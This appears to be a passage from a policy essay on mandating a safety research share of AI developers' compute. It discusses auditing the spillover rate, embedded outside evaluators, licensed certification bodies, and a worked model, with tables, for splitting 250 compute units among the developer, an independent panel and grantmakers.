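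The formula works only if the auditors estimate the rate correctly. If the true rate is 30 percent and they notice only half of the spillover, they set the floor at 235. The company then has 65 units for capabilities plus about 71 from spillover, for a total about 35 higher than the regulator intended. It would therefore have a reason to choose safety projects whose capability benefits are hard to see. One precaution would be to average several auditors' estimates, using the same weights for every company, as the AI Futures Project suggests for assessments of catastrophic risk.

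In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. How much these evaluators can see will depend on the terms, which could be as narrow as Apollo Research's at OpenAI or as broad as METR's employee-level access at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project considers embedding a step beyond giving evaluators a laptop with employee-level access. An embedded evaluator who attended planning meetings might hear which projects managers had rejected, which compute records would not show.

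Neither promise appears to give the evaluators any say over research. They could report that a company was ignoring a fault, which might embarrass it into acting, but they could not assign any compute to the problem.

Even a formal audit may not change what a company does. When FTI Consulting audited the pornography site Pornhub under the EU's rules, it rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and the company again refused to introduce site-wide age verification (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). An auditor of a safety share would need the backing of a regulator that could fine the developer or reduce its capability budget.

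Ball's licensed private bodies could do some of this checking. Each would publish safety standards and audit the developers it certifies once a year. The main safeguard against lax bodies is that if the government revokes a body's license, every developer it certified loses protection from lawsuits, so a careful developer has a reason to avoid a body that attracts careless ones. Ball also suggests making the bodies' staff sell their shares in developers and limiting how many staff come from the industry.

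These bodies could also require some alignment and control research as a condition of certification, since Ball includes such research among his examples of safeguards. They could pass safety findings between developers whose direct cooperation might break antitrust law. But a mandatory share can't rely on bodies that developers may decline to join, and a yearly audit might happen only once during an 18-month takeoff.

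### Splitting the 250 units

If each director controls a portion of the share, the directors don't have to agree on every project. The size of each portion should depend on how well that director chooses projects and how much its researchers can see.

Suppose each director gets two scores between 0 and 1. "Aim" measures how closely its choices match what the public needs, and "access" measures how much of the necessary material its researchers can reach. Multiplying them gives the director's quality, q. Directors run out of good projects, so assume x units given to a director are worth q√x, the same square-root form that Gan uses for the part of safety learning that needs compute. The total value is highest when each director's portion is proportional to its q². The scores below are guesses.

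| Director | Aim | Access | Quality | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 124 |
| Independent panel | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 100 |
| External grantmakers | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 26 |

The developer can see everything but favors its own product. The panel chooses research better, but its researchers must work under an access agreement on the developer's computers. The grantmakers' choices are slightly worse because a few funders with a similar outlook dominate the field, and their access is much worse because many of their researchers would use public models. Their 26 units are about a tenth of the share, roughly what their small staffs could handle at first.

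If the developer is more biased than assumed, its aim might be 0.5 instead of 0.7. If outsiders have worse access than assumed, the panel's score might fall to 0.4 and the grantmakers' to 0.3. The best portions then change as follows. The second row loses one unit to rounding.

| Assumption | Developer | Panel | Grantmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 124 | 100 | 26 |
| Larger developer bias | 83 | 132 | 34 |
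| Worse outside access | 181 | 48 | 21 |
| Both | 143 | 74 | 33 |

With the starting scores, giving all 250 units to the developer would produce about 30 percent less value than the split. The split's advantage depends on the directors finding different projects. If they all chose from the same short list, giving everything to the director with the highest quality score would be better.

Getting the portions slightly wrong would reduce the value of the research only a little. If the law fixed them at 124, 100 and 26 and the developer turned out to be more biased than expected, the research would be worth about 1 percent less than under the best split for that case. If outside access turned out worse than expected, it would be worth about 3 percent less. But the worse access would itself reduce the value of the original split by about a fifth. Legislators would therefore do better to work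 on access terms than to argue over a few percentage points for each director.

The portions would also have to be worth the same in practice. A developer could give the panel its oldest chips, put its jobs at the back of the queue or assign it the least experienced engineers, and still report that it had delivered 100 units. Auditors should compare the chips, waiting times and staff support that each portion receives. They could also track which results other developers adopt. If the panel's methods spread much more widely than the developer's, the regulator would have some evidence that the developer directed its research less well than assumed. This might take a couple of years to show.

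Adjusting the portions according to how much access outsiders have gives the developer an incentive to obstruct them. In the table, its portion grows from 124 units to 181 when outsiders can see less. The law could instead keep the portions fixed and penalize the developer for any refusal of access that auditors found unjustified. For example, if a refusal left the panel unable to use 20 units, the developer would lose 20 of the 50 units it may use to make its models more capable.
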